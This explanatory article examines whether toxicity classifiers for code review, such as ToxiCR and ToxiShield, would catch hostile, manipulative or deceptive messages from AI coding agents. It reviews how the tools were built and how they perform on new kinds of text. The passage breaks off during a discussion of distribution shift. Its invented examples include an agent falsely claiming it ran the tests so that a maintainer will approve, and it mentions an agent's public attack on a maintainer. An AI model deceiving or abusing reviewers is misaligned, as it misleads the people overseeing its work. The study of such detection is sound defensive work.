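# Do toxicity classifiers for code review detect hostile or manipulative messages from AI coding agents?

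## Code review, coding agents and the messages at issue

Toxicity classifiers for code review are programs that flag insulting, threatening or otherwise abusive comments in the discussions where software developers check one another's work. Researchers built them because such comments can drive people out of open-source projects, and trained them on messages between people. Many of the messages in those discussions are now written by AI coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, propose changes or review them with little or no step-by-step human direction. These agents also argue for their own code. It is unclear whether the classifiers still work on agents' messages, and the answer may depend on whether a message abuses its reader, misleads its reader, or does both.

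### From description to merge

Many software teams keep their code in a shared repository and do not let anyone change the main copy directly. A developer who wants to fix a bug works on a separate line of the code, called a branch, and saves the edits in batches called commits, each with a short message about what changed. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a title and written description, for others to review before it joins the main copy. In the process described in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), reviewers examine the change, ask questions and comment on particular lines. If they approve the change, the branch merges into the main copy. They may instead reject it or ask for revisions. When they ask for revisions, the developer adds commits to the same pull request and the reviewers look again.

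Much of this work happens on GitHub, where a reviewer submits each review as a comment, an approval or a request for changes. A repository's administrators can require approvals before anyone can merge a change, so an author may have to persuade a reviewer to approve it.

The description matters a good deal in winning approval. Kamalı and colleagues name understanding a change and the reasons for it as the main difficulty reviewers face, and they cite a study of 333,001 GitHub pull requests in which 34% had an empty description. Confused reviewers sometimes just write "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and let the change through. In a study of the Mozilla project that Kamalı and colleagues also cite, 54% of reviews missed bugs in code that was later approved. A confident, well-written explanation could therefore do much to sway the outcome, even if it is inaccurate.

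### Where agents write

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the company's AI coding agent can plan a change, create the branch, write the commit messages and open the pull request. It makes further changes when someone mentions it in a comment. It also rewrites the title and description as it works through feedback, a feature introduced in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025). The description at approval may therefore differ from the original.

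When the agent finishes, it requests a review from the person who assigned the task. That person can approve the pull request, but if the repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count theirs, and someone else has to approve as well. The agent's text then has to satisfy at least one reader who did not assign the task.

Agents also write code reviews. Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer, performs more than one in five code reviews on the platform and averages about 5.1 comments per review, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it submit approvals that count toward the required number, though the feature is in preview and off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

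One agent's text is increasingly another agent's input. In August, GitHub (2026) extended the AI reviewer's full reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot's coding agent. A week later, GitHub (2026) listed a preview of Agent Merge, which resolves review feedback to get a pull request ready to merge. So an agent may write a pull request's description, a reviewing agent may criticise the code, and an agent may then act on the criticism.

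Agents' messages can appear in five places: pull request descriptions, commit messages, replies to reviewers, review comments, and messages from one agent to another. Descriptions and replies contain most of the agent-to-reviewer justifications, in which an agent explains or defends its change to a human or automated reviewer.

Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which draws on GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. People may have edited many of those drafts, so the figure does not measure how much of the final text came from agents.

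The readers of review comments have also changed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of the 12,975 that had one, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. More than a quarter of the comments people wrote were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check.

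Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as having no review if a maintainer, meaning someone responsible for running a project, merged it without commenting, even though the maintainer may have read the change. Low human participation was also not specific to agents' work. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, a human visibly took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. A classifier run on all the review comments in such a repository would mostly process machine-written text.

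### Hostile, manipulative, deceptive or just wrong

Suppose an agent opens a pull request that rewrites a date parser, and a maintainer asks whether the new code handles time zones. Here are four invented replies.

A hostile message openly attacks, demeans or threatens its target: "Line 40 converts every zone to UTC, as you'd know if you could read. People this clueless shouldn't maintain a parser." If line 40 does convert every zone to UTC, the maintainer has received a correct answer along with the insult.

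A manipulative message steers its reader by pressure, false authority, flattery or similar means instead of by good reasons. An example is "Someone with your experience can see at a glance that this is fine. The release goes out tonight and the whole team is waiting on you." The release may well go out tonight, but neither sentence is about time zones.

A deceptive message leads its reader to believe something false, and the agent writes it for that purpose. For example, an agent tells a maintainer, "Good question, thanks! I ran the full test suite, including the time-zone cases, and everything passes." The agent ran no tests, and its working notes include a plan to report that the tests passed so that the maintainer will approve.

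The last reply is false, but the mistake is honest: "Good question, thanks! The date library converts every input to UTC before parsing, so time zones are safe." The library did this until its latest version, and the agent relied on old documentation. The maintainer still ends up with a false belief.

| Reply | Tone | Claim about the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Abusive | True | To answer and to insult |
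| Manipulative | Friendly | No relevant claim | To get approval without a reason |
| Deceptive | Friendly | False | To get approval through a false belief |
| Merely false | Friendly | False | To answer |

Tone and intent vary independently in these messages. The rudest reply is the only one that gives the maintainer accurate information about the code, while the deceptive one is entirely polite. Adding "you idiot" to the claim about the test suite would make that message hostile as well as deceptive, and deleting the insults from the reply about line 40 would leave an ordinary helpful answer.

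The deceptive and the merely false replies differ only in purpose, which their wording does not reveal. There is often other evidence, so one can distinguish them without settling whether an AI system has intentions in the human sense. For instance, GitHub provides session logs of its agent's reasoning and validation steps, and a log with no test run would show that the claim about the test suite was false. Another useful check is to compare a pull request's description with its code changes. A mismatch between the two is called a message-code inconsistency, and it can result from either deception or a mistake.

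### What a classifier does with a message

A text classifier assigns a score to a piece of text. Perspective, a general-purpose toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw team, is a typical example. *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR* (Sarker, Turzo and colleagues, 2023) describes its score as a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is toxic. The user picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and flags every message that scores above it. During training, the classifier is adjusted until its output matches, as closely as possible, the labels that people have given to a large set of example messages.

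To judge the result, one compares the flags with the labels of careful human readers. Imagine 1,000 review messages, of which 20 are truly hostile:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not hostile | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly hostile, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of truly hostile messages that the classifier flags, 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

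F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 on rare messages by flagging everything. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is much less informative. In this example it is 98.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 98%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, because the classifier produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the hostile messages.

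Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that belong to the class. If only 2 messages in 1,000 are hostile, the same classifier, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, will on average catch 1.5 of them and raise about 10 false alarms, so its precision drops to roughly 13%. Sarker and colleagues describe toxic messages as rare in open-source communities. The rate among agents' messages may differ, and a precision figure from human comments does not carry over unless the two rates match.

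### What software researchers have measured

Several research groups have studied unpleasant behaviour among developers, each with its own concept. Sarker and colleagues collect the definitions:

- Toxicity, in their own earlier work, covers insults and offensive names, threats, personal attacks, swearing, flirtation and references to sexual activity.
- Incivility, which Ferreira and colleagues studied, is an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward a discussion, its participants or its topics.
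- Pushback, from Egelman and colleagues, is the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change.
- Destructive criticism, from Gunawardena and colleagues, is negative feedback that is vague and harsh or sarcastic, contains threats, or blames poor work on a person's flaws.

The reply about line 40 counts as toxic and uncivil. It is not pushback, because pushback comes from a reviewer who is holding up a change, and here the agent is the change's author. None of the definitions includes flattery, false urgency or false statements, so a person labelling messages for toxicity would correctly mark the other three replies as clean. A classifier trained on such labels learns to give messages like these low scores.

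There are therefore two separate questions. The first is whether the classifiers detect hostile messages from agents, such as one agent's public attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library. An insult fits the definition of toxicity whoever wrote it, so the uncertainty is about transfer, or how well a classifier performs on a different kind of text from its training data. An agent might attack someone in several grammatical paragraphs without swearing, and a classifier trained on short, angry human comments could miss that. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

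The other question is whether the classifiers detect manipulative or deceptive messages. Nobody trained them to do this, so they could succeed only where such messages happen to share wording with toxic ones, and the cheerful report about the test suite contains no such wording. No published study appears to have run a code review classifier on agents' own messages, so the evidence on both questions is indirect.

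There are still decent reasons to try toxicity classifiers on agents' messages. They are publicly available and take little compute to run, and at least one, ToxiCR, was trained on code review comments. That is some advantage, because developers routinely "kill" processes and delete "dead" code, and Sarker and colleagues note that general-purpose detectors often mistake such words for abuse. The classifiers also need only the message. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger's agent often can't see the agent's logs, but can still run a classifier on what it wrote.

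## How toxicity classifiers for code review are built and tested

ToxiCR is a useful classifier to examine because Sarker and colleagues published its code, trained models and training comments. Its high scores depend on which comments they collected, what they labeled toxic and how they tested the classifier. Several of these choices matter for machine-written messages.

### Choosing the comments

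The comments come from four large open-source projects: Android, Chromium OS, LibreOffice and OpenStack. For OpenStack alone, Sarker and colleagues downloaded about 2.1 million comments from 670,996 code reviews. To find automated accounts, they searched for keywords such as "bot", "auto", "build" and "jenkins" (Jenkins is a program that builds and tests code). They then checked the candidates by hand and removed all comments from the confirmed bots.

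Toxic comments would have made up less than 1% of a random sample of code review comments. To find enough of them, the researchers ran every comment through Perspective. They kept all 4,118 OpenStack comments that scored above 0.5 and added 9,000 that scored lower, taking 1,800 from each of five equal score bands. They had already built a set of 6,533 comments from the other three projects in the same way. The combined dataset has 19,651 comments, of which 3,757 (19.1%) are toxic.

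This way of sampling affects what the classifier can learn. Of the 14,510 comments that Perspective scored below 0.5, only 638 were toxic. The other 3,119 toxic examples, 83% of the total, scored 0.5 or higher. A hostile OpenStack comment with wording that Perspective misses could enter the dataset only if it was among the 9,000 low-scoring comments chosen from roughly 2.1 million.

Sarker and colleagues accept that their dataset could be missing whole categories of toxic comment, but they consider the risk negligible because the dataset is large. Its size does little to reduce this risk, since more comments chosen by the same filter would leave the same gap.

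### Labelling them

Two of the researchers labelled each comment as toxic or non-toxic, using nine rules. Under the first seven, a comment is toxic if it contains:

1. profanity
2. an acronym that stands for profanity, such as "WTF"
3. an insult to another person or entity
4. an attack on someone's identity, such as their religion or nationality
5. aggression or a threat
6. a reference to sexual activity, even an implicit one
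7. flirtation

Rule 8 is an exception for modesty. Developers often call themselves or their own work "stupid", and such a comment is non-toxic unless one of the first seven rules applies. Rule 9 classifies all other comments as non-toxic.

On the OpenStack comments, the two raters agreed 96.1% of the time before discussing their disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is very high for a judgement as subjective as toxicity. However, the raters came from the team that wrote the rules, so outsiders might agree with them less often.

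### From a comment to a score

ToxiCR cleans up each comment before classifying it. It deletes web addresses and symbols, writes out contractions ("doesn't" becomes "does not") and removes repeated letters, so that "duumbbbb" becomes "dumb". It also uses patterns for 85 common swear words to restore disguised ones, such as those with an asterisk in place of a letter.

Three further steps are optional. One splits variable names into words, so that "isCrap" becomes "is Crap". Another deletes 90 programming keywords, such as "while" and "catch". The last counts the profane words in the comment and gives the classifier that number as an extra input.

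The program then turns the words into numbers. The simplest method it offers, tf-idf, gives a word more weight the more often it appears in the comment and less weight the more comments it appears in. Tf-idf ignores word order, so a classifier that uses it cannot distinguish "The code is fine, you are stupid" from "You are fine, the code is stupid". BERT, a language model from Google, avoids this problem by representing each word based on the words around it. Google trained it on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and Sarker and colleagues then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on their labelled comments.

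The ToxiCR study tested ten algorithms: five classical ones that use tf-idf, four neural networks that use pretrained word embeddings, and BERT. The table shows results on the ToxiCR dataset for the best classical algorithm, BERT, and Google's unmodified Perspective model. Precision, recall and F1 are for the toxic class.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 45% | 70% | 55% | 78% |
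| Random forest with profanity count | 91.7% | 84.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% |
| BERT with keywords removed | 90.7% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 95.8% |

For comparison, a program that flagged nothing would reach about 81% accuracy on this dataset.

The random forest, which takes a majority vote among many simple decision trees, scored an F1 of 85.9%. Adding the profanity count raised this to 87.9%, within a point of BERT, so much of what the raters called toxic must be easy to recognise from its vocabulary alone. The random forest also trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while BERT needs 27 minutes on a high-end graphics card.

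### What the classifier gets wrong

BERT missed 483 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 373 clean ones. Sarker and colleagues read all 856 misclassified comments and attributed a little under half of the errors to a general failure to identify a comment's meaning in context. In one of the wrongly flagged comments, a developer blamed a "messed up rebase", meaning a botched attempt to move some edits onto a newer version of the code.

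Words with a technical meaning account for about another 40% of the errors. The classifier flagged a harmless remark about the programming command "die". It also missed a harsh remark that called some code "junk", because developers mostly use that word neutrally. Self-deprecation caused most of the remaining errors.

The classifier's failures on rare words are the most relevant to agents. It missed a reviewer's complaint about "uneducated programmers" and a rant about "stupidity", a word that appears in very few of the training comments. It also missed most attacks on people's identity because the training data had too few examples of them. An agent that insults a maintainer in plain but unusual words could go undetected for the same reason.

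### What cross-validation can show

The scores in the table come from tenfold cross-validation. The researchers split the dataset at random into ten parts, each with the same share of toxic comments. They trained the classifier on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. For BERT and the neural networks, they trained on eight of the nine parts and used the other to decide when to stop training. They ran this procedure five times and averaged the results.

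This is a sound way to check that a classifier has learned something general rather than just memorised its examples. It gives good reason to expect that ToxiCR would usually agree with the same raters about further comments sampled in the same way from the same projects.

Ten-fold cross-validation cannot reveal a gap that all ten parts of the dataset share. If Perspective's filter excluded some kind of hostility, the test comments lack it too, so the classifier's score doesn't drop for missing it. Random splitting can also put comments from the same argument in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier. Precision would be lower in normal use, because 19% of the dataset's comments are toxic, compared with less than 1% in ordinary code review.

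### Bots, swearing and false claims

Removing the bots made sense for a study of how developers treat one another, but it means that ToxiCR's scores, including the 88.9%, reflect only comments written by people, apart from any bot comments that slipped through. Keeping the bots would not have helped much in assessing today's coding agents, because the comments predate them.

The researchers began with labelling guidelines from the team behind Perspective, which give an enthusiastic thank-you containing a swear word as an example of "Not Toxic, or Hard to say". They changed this because they wanted a standard for professional settings. Not everyone would agree with that standard. *Combating Toxic Language* (Zhuo, Yang and Peng, 2025) notes that when a developer called a software feature "a pain in the ass", some readers would take this as ordinary grumbling.

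ToxiCR's rules count an agent's message as toxic if it contains profanity, even when the tone is cheerful. Insults without profanity also count as toxic, but the classifier has fewer examples of them to learn from. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports that profanity makes up nearly half of the samples, which must refer to the toxic samples, and that other forms of toxicity are underrepresented.

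The nine rules and the definition behind them do not cover false statements. Manipulation counts as toxic only when it involves a threat or open aggression, such as an agent warning a maintainer of consequences if a change is not merged. A higher F1 on this dataset therefore does not show that a classifier is better at detecting deception.

### ToxiSpanSE and ToxiShield

Later tools have improved on ToxiCR. ToxiSpanSE, for example, marks the words that make a comment toxic, so a moderator can see at once whether a flag is reasonable. However, ToxiSpanSE does not widen the definition of toxicity.

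ToxiShield is a browser extension that checks a GitHub comment while the developer is writing it. If its classifier finds the comment toxic, the tool names the type of toxicity, explains the problem and suggests a politer version. Anindya and colleagues use 11 types, including trolling, entitlement, arrogance and abuse directed at code as well as more familiar ones. Sarcasm and condescension count only when a comment also fits one of the 11 types.

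To find subtler forms of hostility, the researchers scored about 15 million pull request comments with a retrained version of ToxiCR and divided those scoring at least 0.10 into five bands. An annotator read through each band until they had found 2,100 toxic comments. Those from the lowest band included remarks such as "Please try to understand the code you're commenting on." A second annotator rejected 380 of the 10,500, which left 10,120.

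The non-toxic class began as 30,000 randomly drawn comments, which the first annotator confirmed were harmless. A keyword filter then removed 1,359 for explicit profanity. The final dataset has 38,761 comments.

The best classifier was again a fine-tuned BERT, which reached 98% precision, 96% recall and 97% F1 on 3,877 comments held back for testing. The original ToxiCR scored 80% F1 on the same comments, about nine points below its score on its own data. The broader definition of toxicity probably explains part of that drop, but cross-validation on the old dataset did not predict it.

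The 97% probably overstates the new classifier's performance as well. Its toxic examples came from a targeted search, and its non-toxic examples came from ordinary review comments with the swearing filtered out, so the data probably includes few harsh but acceptable comments, which are the hard ones to classify. Even so, the classifier missed 36 toxic comments, and 81% of them involved sarcasm, passive aggression, mockery or similar problems of context. Ten developers tried the extension for two weeks, and one reported that sarcastic and frustrated comments "did not come up on the toxicity radar".

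Naming the type of toxicity was much harder. Anindya and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on this task, prompting them with definitions and examples. The test set had 1,200 comments, 532 of them toxic. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a macro-averaged F1 of 42%, which counts each of the 12 categories (the 11 types plus non-toxic) equally, however rare it is. Its F1 averaged over all the comments was 75%.

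The gap between the two averages comes from the rare and ambiguous types. In a version of the results with one label per comment, the model correctly identified 168 of 245 profane comments, but only 10 of 49 that abused code and 2 of 17 that showed entitlement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better, but some categories would still have too few examples to measure performance well.

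### A small test on machine-written comments

One part of the ToxiShield study comes close to testing a toxicity classifier on machine-written text, although that was not its purpose. Anindya and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.2, rewrite 2,018 toxic comments in a professional tone, then used ToxiCR to check whether the rewrites were still toxic. ToxiCR flagged 78 of them.

The researchers read those 78 and found that 20 were still toxic. Another 35 contained an offensive string in the name of a user, variable or file, such as a variable called "is_disgusting_for". The remaining 23 were plain mistakes by the classifier, and fragments of code triggered some of them. So ToxiCR raised false alarms on roughly 3% of the rewrites.

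That rate is modest, but it would produce many false alarms on a busy repository. If 1% of messages were toxic, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the toxic messages about three to one. However, the rewrites began as toxic comments from people, so they may contain more offensive names than typical messages. The researchers also examined only the flagged rewrites, so the exercise gives no estimate of recall. Nor does it test how well ToxiCR would detect hostile messages from a language model.

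### Length

The classifier behind ToxiShield is available for download, and Hugging Face's *Model Card for toxishield* describes its limits. The training comments are short, with a median of about 80 characters and a maximum of 998. The classifier is for English only, and nobody has validated it on text outside GitHub pull requests and code review. The card recommends using it to select comments for human review and advises against automatic blocking.

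Eighty characters is one short sentence, and even the invented reply about the test suite is longer, at about 100. An agent's brief answer to a reviewer falls within the range of the training data, but a pull request description with several paragraphs and a list of changes may not.

In their published experiments, Anindya and colleagues cut each comment off at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is usually less than 100 words of English, and fewer still if the text is full of code. With the same setting, an insult in the third paragraph of a description would not affect the score. A user could split long messages and score each piece, but with a classifier tuned on whole comments, every extra piece would be another chance for a false alarm.

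### Prompting a language model instead

A general-purpose language model can also classify toxicity when given a prompt that describes the task. This approach needs no training data, and developers can change the definition of toxicity by editing the prompt. An early example is *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023), which compared several prompt wordings on 1,597 issue comments, 102 of them toxic. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter model to assign first-pass labels to GitHub conversations. Its prompt separates hostility toward people from harsh criticism of code, which a rule against all profanity can't reliably do.

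In the ToxiShield comparison, Anindya and colleagues prompted GPT-4o without examples. It had 96% precision but only 48% recall, so it missed about half of the toxic comments. Some of those misses may reflect a different definition of toxicity from the annotators', since GPT-4o had no labelled comments from which to learn their conventions, while the fine-tuned BERT had tens of thousands.

A broader comparison from 2025 reached a similar result. In *404*, Patrício, Eufrásio and colleagues tested ten small language models on 6,879 GitHub comments, 1,936 of them uncivil. They tried five styles of prompt, from a bare instruction to one that told the model to act as a GitHub moderator and defined each kind of incivility. GPT-4o mini with the moderator prompt did best, with 74% precision, 60% recall and 66% F1 on the uncivil comments. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they fine-tuned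 on the same data, scored one point higher.

They then asked the models to identify the kind of incivility in 5,871 comments from conversations that project maintainers had locked. The table shows the best F1 among the 50 combinations of model and prompt for four of the nine kinds.

| Kind of incivility | Comments in the dataset | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 23 | 61% |
| Mocking | 176 | 31% |
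| Insulting | 174 | 29% |
| Irony | 64 | 12% |

These scores understate how often the models detected a problem, because a mocking comment labelled as an insult counts as an error. The result for irony is still very poor. Patrício and colleagues attribute poor performance on such categories to subtle cues and dependence on context. An ironic comment may consist entirely of polite words, and the models classified each message without the surrounding conversation.

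All of these models are small or date from around 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may handle sarcasm much better. The figures above are best read as a record of what cheap, widely available models could do, and projects that want to screen every comment may well prefer such models.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 and will remain active until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool.

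ToxiCR and ToxiShield can still classify comments after the shutdown because neither needs Perspective to do so. The shutdown does affect STRUDEL, an earlier toxicity detector for software discussions that uses the Perspective score as one of its inputs. It also prevents anyone from repeating the sampling behind ToxiCR's dataset.

It was already doubtful that Perspective API scores could be reproduced exactly. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a record of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

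ToxiCR's figures contain a similar discrepancy. When Sarker and colleagues were choosing comments, Perspective gave a score above 0.5 to 83% of those that raters later labeled toxic. When they tested it on the full dataset with the same threshold, its recall was 70%. One possible explanation is that Perspective was updated without notice between the two runs.

Perspective also had an undocumented length limit. Hartmann and colleagues note that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Earlier studies that used it on long messages may therefore have measured little more than the opening paragraphs. Researchers who want to re-examine such work can use the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

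## What happens when these classifiers move to other human text

Researchers have several times tested a toxicity detector on a different kind of human writing from the kind it was trained on, and measured how much worse it did. If a detector trained on web forums fails on code review comments written by people, it would be rash to trust it on messages from AI agents. These results are only a rough guide, since agents' prose could be further from the training comments than writing from any human setting, or in some respects closer.

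### The 2020 benchmark

The work that led to ToxiCR began when Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) tested existing tools in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*. They labelled 6,533 code review comments, which later became part of ToxiCR's dataset, and 4,140 messages from the Ethereum project's channel on Gitter, a chat service for developers. Their baseline was 3,000 online comments from Jigsaw's labelled test data.

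They ran five detectors on all three sets. STRUDEL, from a lab at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only one designed for software discussions. It gets a Perspective score for the original comment. It then replaces words that are unusually common in software writing with neutral filler and scores the result for politeness. A simple classifier, trained on a few hundred GitHub issue comments, combines the two scores.

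The other four were general-purpose tools: Perspective, a neural network called DPCNN, a version of BERT, and a hate speech detector trained on tweets. DPCNN and BERT were trained on Jigsaw's comment data.

| Detector | F1, online comments | F1, Gitter chat | F1, code review | Precision, code review | Recall, code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 86% | 75% | 52% | 40% | 76% |
| STRUDEL | 84% | 73% | 50% | 35% | 86% |
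| DPCNN | 86% | 65% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| BERT | 86% | 66% | 37% | 66% | 25% |
| Hate speech detector | 58% | 38% | 10% | 71% | 5% |

Every detector did worse on chat than on online comments, and worst on code review. Chat is closer than code review to ordinary online talk, and the Gitter messages contained more swearing, which most of the tools recognise reliably.

Perspective and STRUDEL still found most of the toxic review comments, but most of their flags were wrong. DPCNN and BERT were right about two-thirds of the time when they flagged a comment, but they missed more than 70% of the toxic ones. No one could have predicted this difference from the baseline scores, because Perspective, DPCNN and BERT all had a baseline F1 of 86%. Anyone who runs a detector on agents' messages should therefore be prepared for either many false flags or many missed toxic messages.

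STRUDEL's specialised design brought no visible benefit. Its F1 was slightly below Perspective's, and the two tools mostly flagged the same comments.

The sampling method exaggerates part of the drop. The researchers included all 3,213 review comments that Perspective had scored above 0.5, out of about 1.34 million, and these made up almost half the sample. Only 1,310 comments in the whole sample were toxic, so many of the clean ones were comments that Perspective had flagged. A random sample would have contained far fewer of these. Perspective's own precision of 40% is probably realistic, however, because the sample included every comment it had flagged.

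### "Kill", "dead" and "stupid"

Sarker and colleagues read the comments that most of the tools got wrong and found that many contained ordinary technical words. Besides "kill" and "dead", these included "execute" (run a program), "dump" (save data to a file), "dummy" (a placeholder), "naked" pointer (a plain reference to a place in memory) and "daemon" (a program that runs in the background). Some tools also flagged unfamiliar names in capital letters, such as DCHECK.

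One remedy is to ignore such words, roughly as STRUDEL does before it scores politeness, but a detector then loses evidence when developers use them as insults. For example, the same dataset has a comment that calls a colleague's change "garbage" and a message that tells someone to kill themselves.

To tell whether a comment containing "stupid" or "dumb" is toxic, a detector has to work out whom or what the word describes. Most of the tools flagged every such comment, including those in which people called their own questions stupid.

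Machine output causes false alarms too. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of toxicity in bug reports, found that ".ass" and "nerd-font" triggered false detections when they appeared in stack traces, the listings that a program prints when it crashes. The first is a subtitle file extension and the second refers to a family of fonts. An agent that pastes error logs into its messages could trigger the same false detections.

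### What retraining recovered

Sarker and colleagues were able to retrain two of the five detectors on the developers' messages, and tested them by tenfold cross-validation. On code review, DPCNN's F1 rose from 41% to 88% (40% and 87% in the ToxiCR paper), and BERT's from 37% to 73%. On Gitter, DPCNN's F1 rose from 65% to 74%, and BERT's from 66% to 86%.

The 88% may be a little high. The precision and recall reported with it imply an accuracy of about 95%, but the reported accuracy is 92%. The same kind of network scored only 78% when Sarker and colleagues retrained it on the larger ToxiCR dataset. Even so, the improvement is large, and retraining also raised STRUDEL's score on the ToxiCR dataset from 55% to 85%.

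Classifiers trained on developers' language seem to transfer better. In the ToxiCR study, the researchers trained BERT on code review comments alone and tested it on the Gitter messages. It reached an F1 of 84.7%, compared with 85.6% for a BERT model trained and cross-validated on Gitter. The transferred model had higher precision (90% against 84%) but lower recall (80% against 88%).

This is the most encouraging transfer result, but the test was fairly easy. The same team labelled both datasets under the same rules and used Perspective to select both, so little differed between them except writing style and the share of toxic messages.

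### ToxiCR on 101.5 million comments

*The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025) applied ToxiCR to a much larger dataset, pull requests from 2,828 GitHub projects. ToxiCR flagged roughly 756,000 of about 101.5 million comments, or 0.74%.

Two raters labelled a random sample of 600 flagged comments under ToxiCR's original rules and judged 532 to be toxic, a precision of about 89%. The difference from ToxiCR's original precision of 90.7% is within the margin of error of 2.6 percentage points.

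ToxiCR had flagged all 600 of these comments, so they can't be used to find toxic comments it missed. To measure recall, the researchers used 896 sentences that an earlier study had marked as uncivil. These came from locked GitHub issues, which are discussions that maintainers had closed to further comments. Two of the researchers relabelled the sentences under ToxiCR's rules, and ToxiCR detected 87% of the ones they labelled toxic, almost the same as its original recall of 87.4%.

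The recall test is useful because people picked out the uncivil sentences, so Perspective's failures to detect incivility could not have affected the selection. But the sentences came from locked issues, where hostility may be more open than in a routine review. ToxiCR's recall on ordinary pull request comments is still unknown.

Directly measuring how many toxic comments a classifier misses would take a lot of reading. If 1% of comments are toxic and the classifier finds 87% of them, 10,000 unflagged comments will contain only about 13 toxic ones. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* reports this kind of check on its own system. A manual reading of 4,800 conversations that the system had classified as non-toxic found 4 toxic ones.

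ToxiCR mostly found blunt comments. Of the 532 that were confirmed, 58% contained profanity, 17% were insults and fewer than 1% were arrogant. This pattern may reflect how developers behave, what ToxiCR is good at detecting, or both.

ToxiCR kept its precision when it was tested on thousands of projects instead of four. But humans still wrote the comments. Sarker and colleagues again removed bot accounts, and they finished collecting data in January 2023, before coding agents were common.

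### ToxiShield on whole conversations

ToxiShield's classifier did much worse when other researchers tested it. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 97% on ToxiShield's own pull request comments. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation* describes training the classifier with the public code and data and running it on 5,000 hand-checked GitHub conversations, where its F1 on the toxic ones was 14.8%.

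The paper does not report precision or recall, but we can calculate them approximately from its other figures. About 197 of the 5,000 conversations were toxic, and the classifier's overall accuracy was 84.3%. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it detected about 68 toxic conversations and wrongly flagged about 656 clean ones, so its recall was about 35% and its precision about 9%. According to the researchers, it often reacted to isolated frustration or negative wording without accounting for the surrounding discussion.

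The test was hard for ToxiShield because its makers had trained it on single comments, while the test used whole threads of at least two comments. The test also used a different definition of toxicity, which included dismissive language that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. Length alone probably does not explain the result, since half of the conversations in the full collection had 41 words or fewer.

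The small language model in the researchers' own system scored 97% on the same conversations. The comparison is biased in its favor because the sample left out every conversation that the system had marked as doubtful. Still, the result suggests that these conversations were possible to classify.

ToxiShield's result is also a warning about running a comment classifier on agents' pull request descriptions without a fresh test.

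### Three kinds of distribution shift

To compare the results above, let x be a message and y its label, with y = 1 for toxic and y = 0 for clean. P(x) is how often each message occurs, P(y) is the base rate of each label, and P(y|x) is the probability that a careful reader would give message x the label y. Any of these can differ between the training data and the data the classifier is used on.

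The first possibility is covariate shift, where P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Technical uses of "kill" and "dead" are an example. A reader would call a request to kill unneeded code harmless on any website, but a detector trained on general online comments has seen few such sentences. The move from code review to Gitter is a milder case.

Retraining on labelled examples from the new setting can correct for this kind of shift if the examples cover what occurs there. Zhuo and colleagues suggest offsetting the shortage of toxic comments with synthetic ones made by interpolating between existing examples. This can balance the toxic and non-toxic classes, but it will not add kinds of hostility missing from the original data.

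Prior shift occurs when the proportion of toxic messages, P(y), changes but the typical toxic and clean messages stay the same. Something similar happened early on with STRUDEL. Its precision was 91% on its own test data, which came from a set where about a quarter of the comments were toxic, but 50% on 100,000 randomly sampled GitHub issues.

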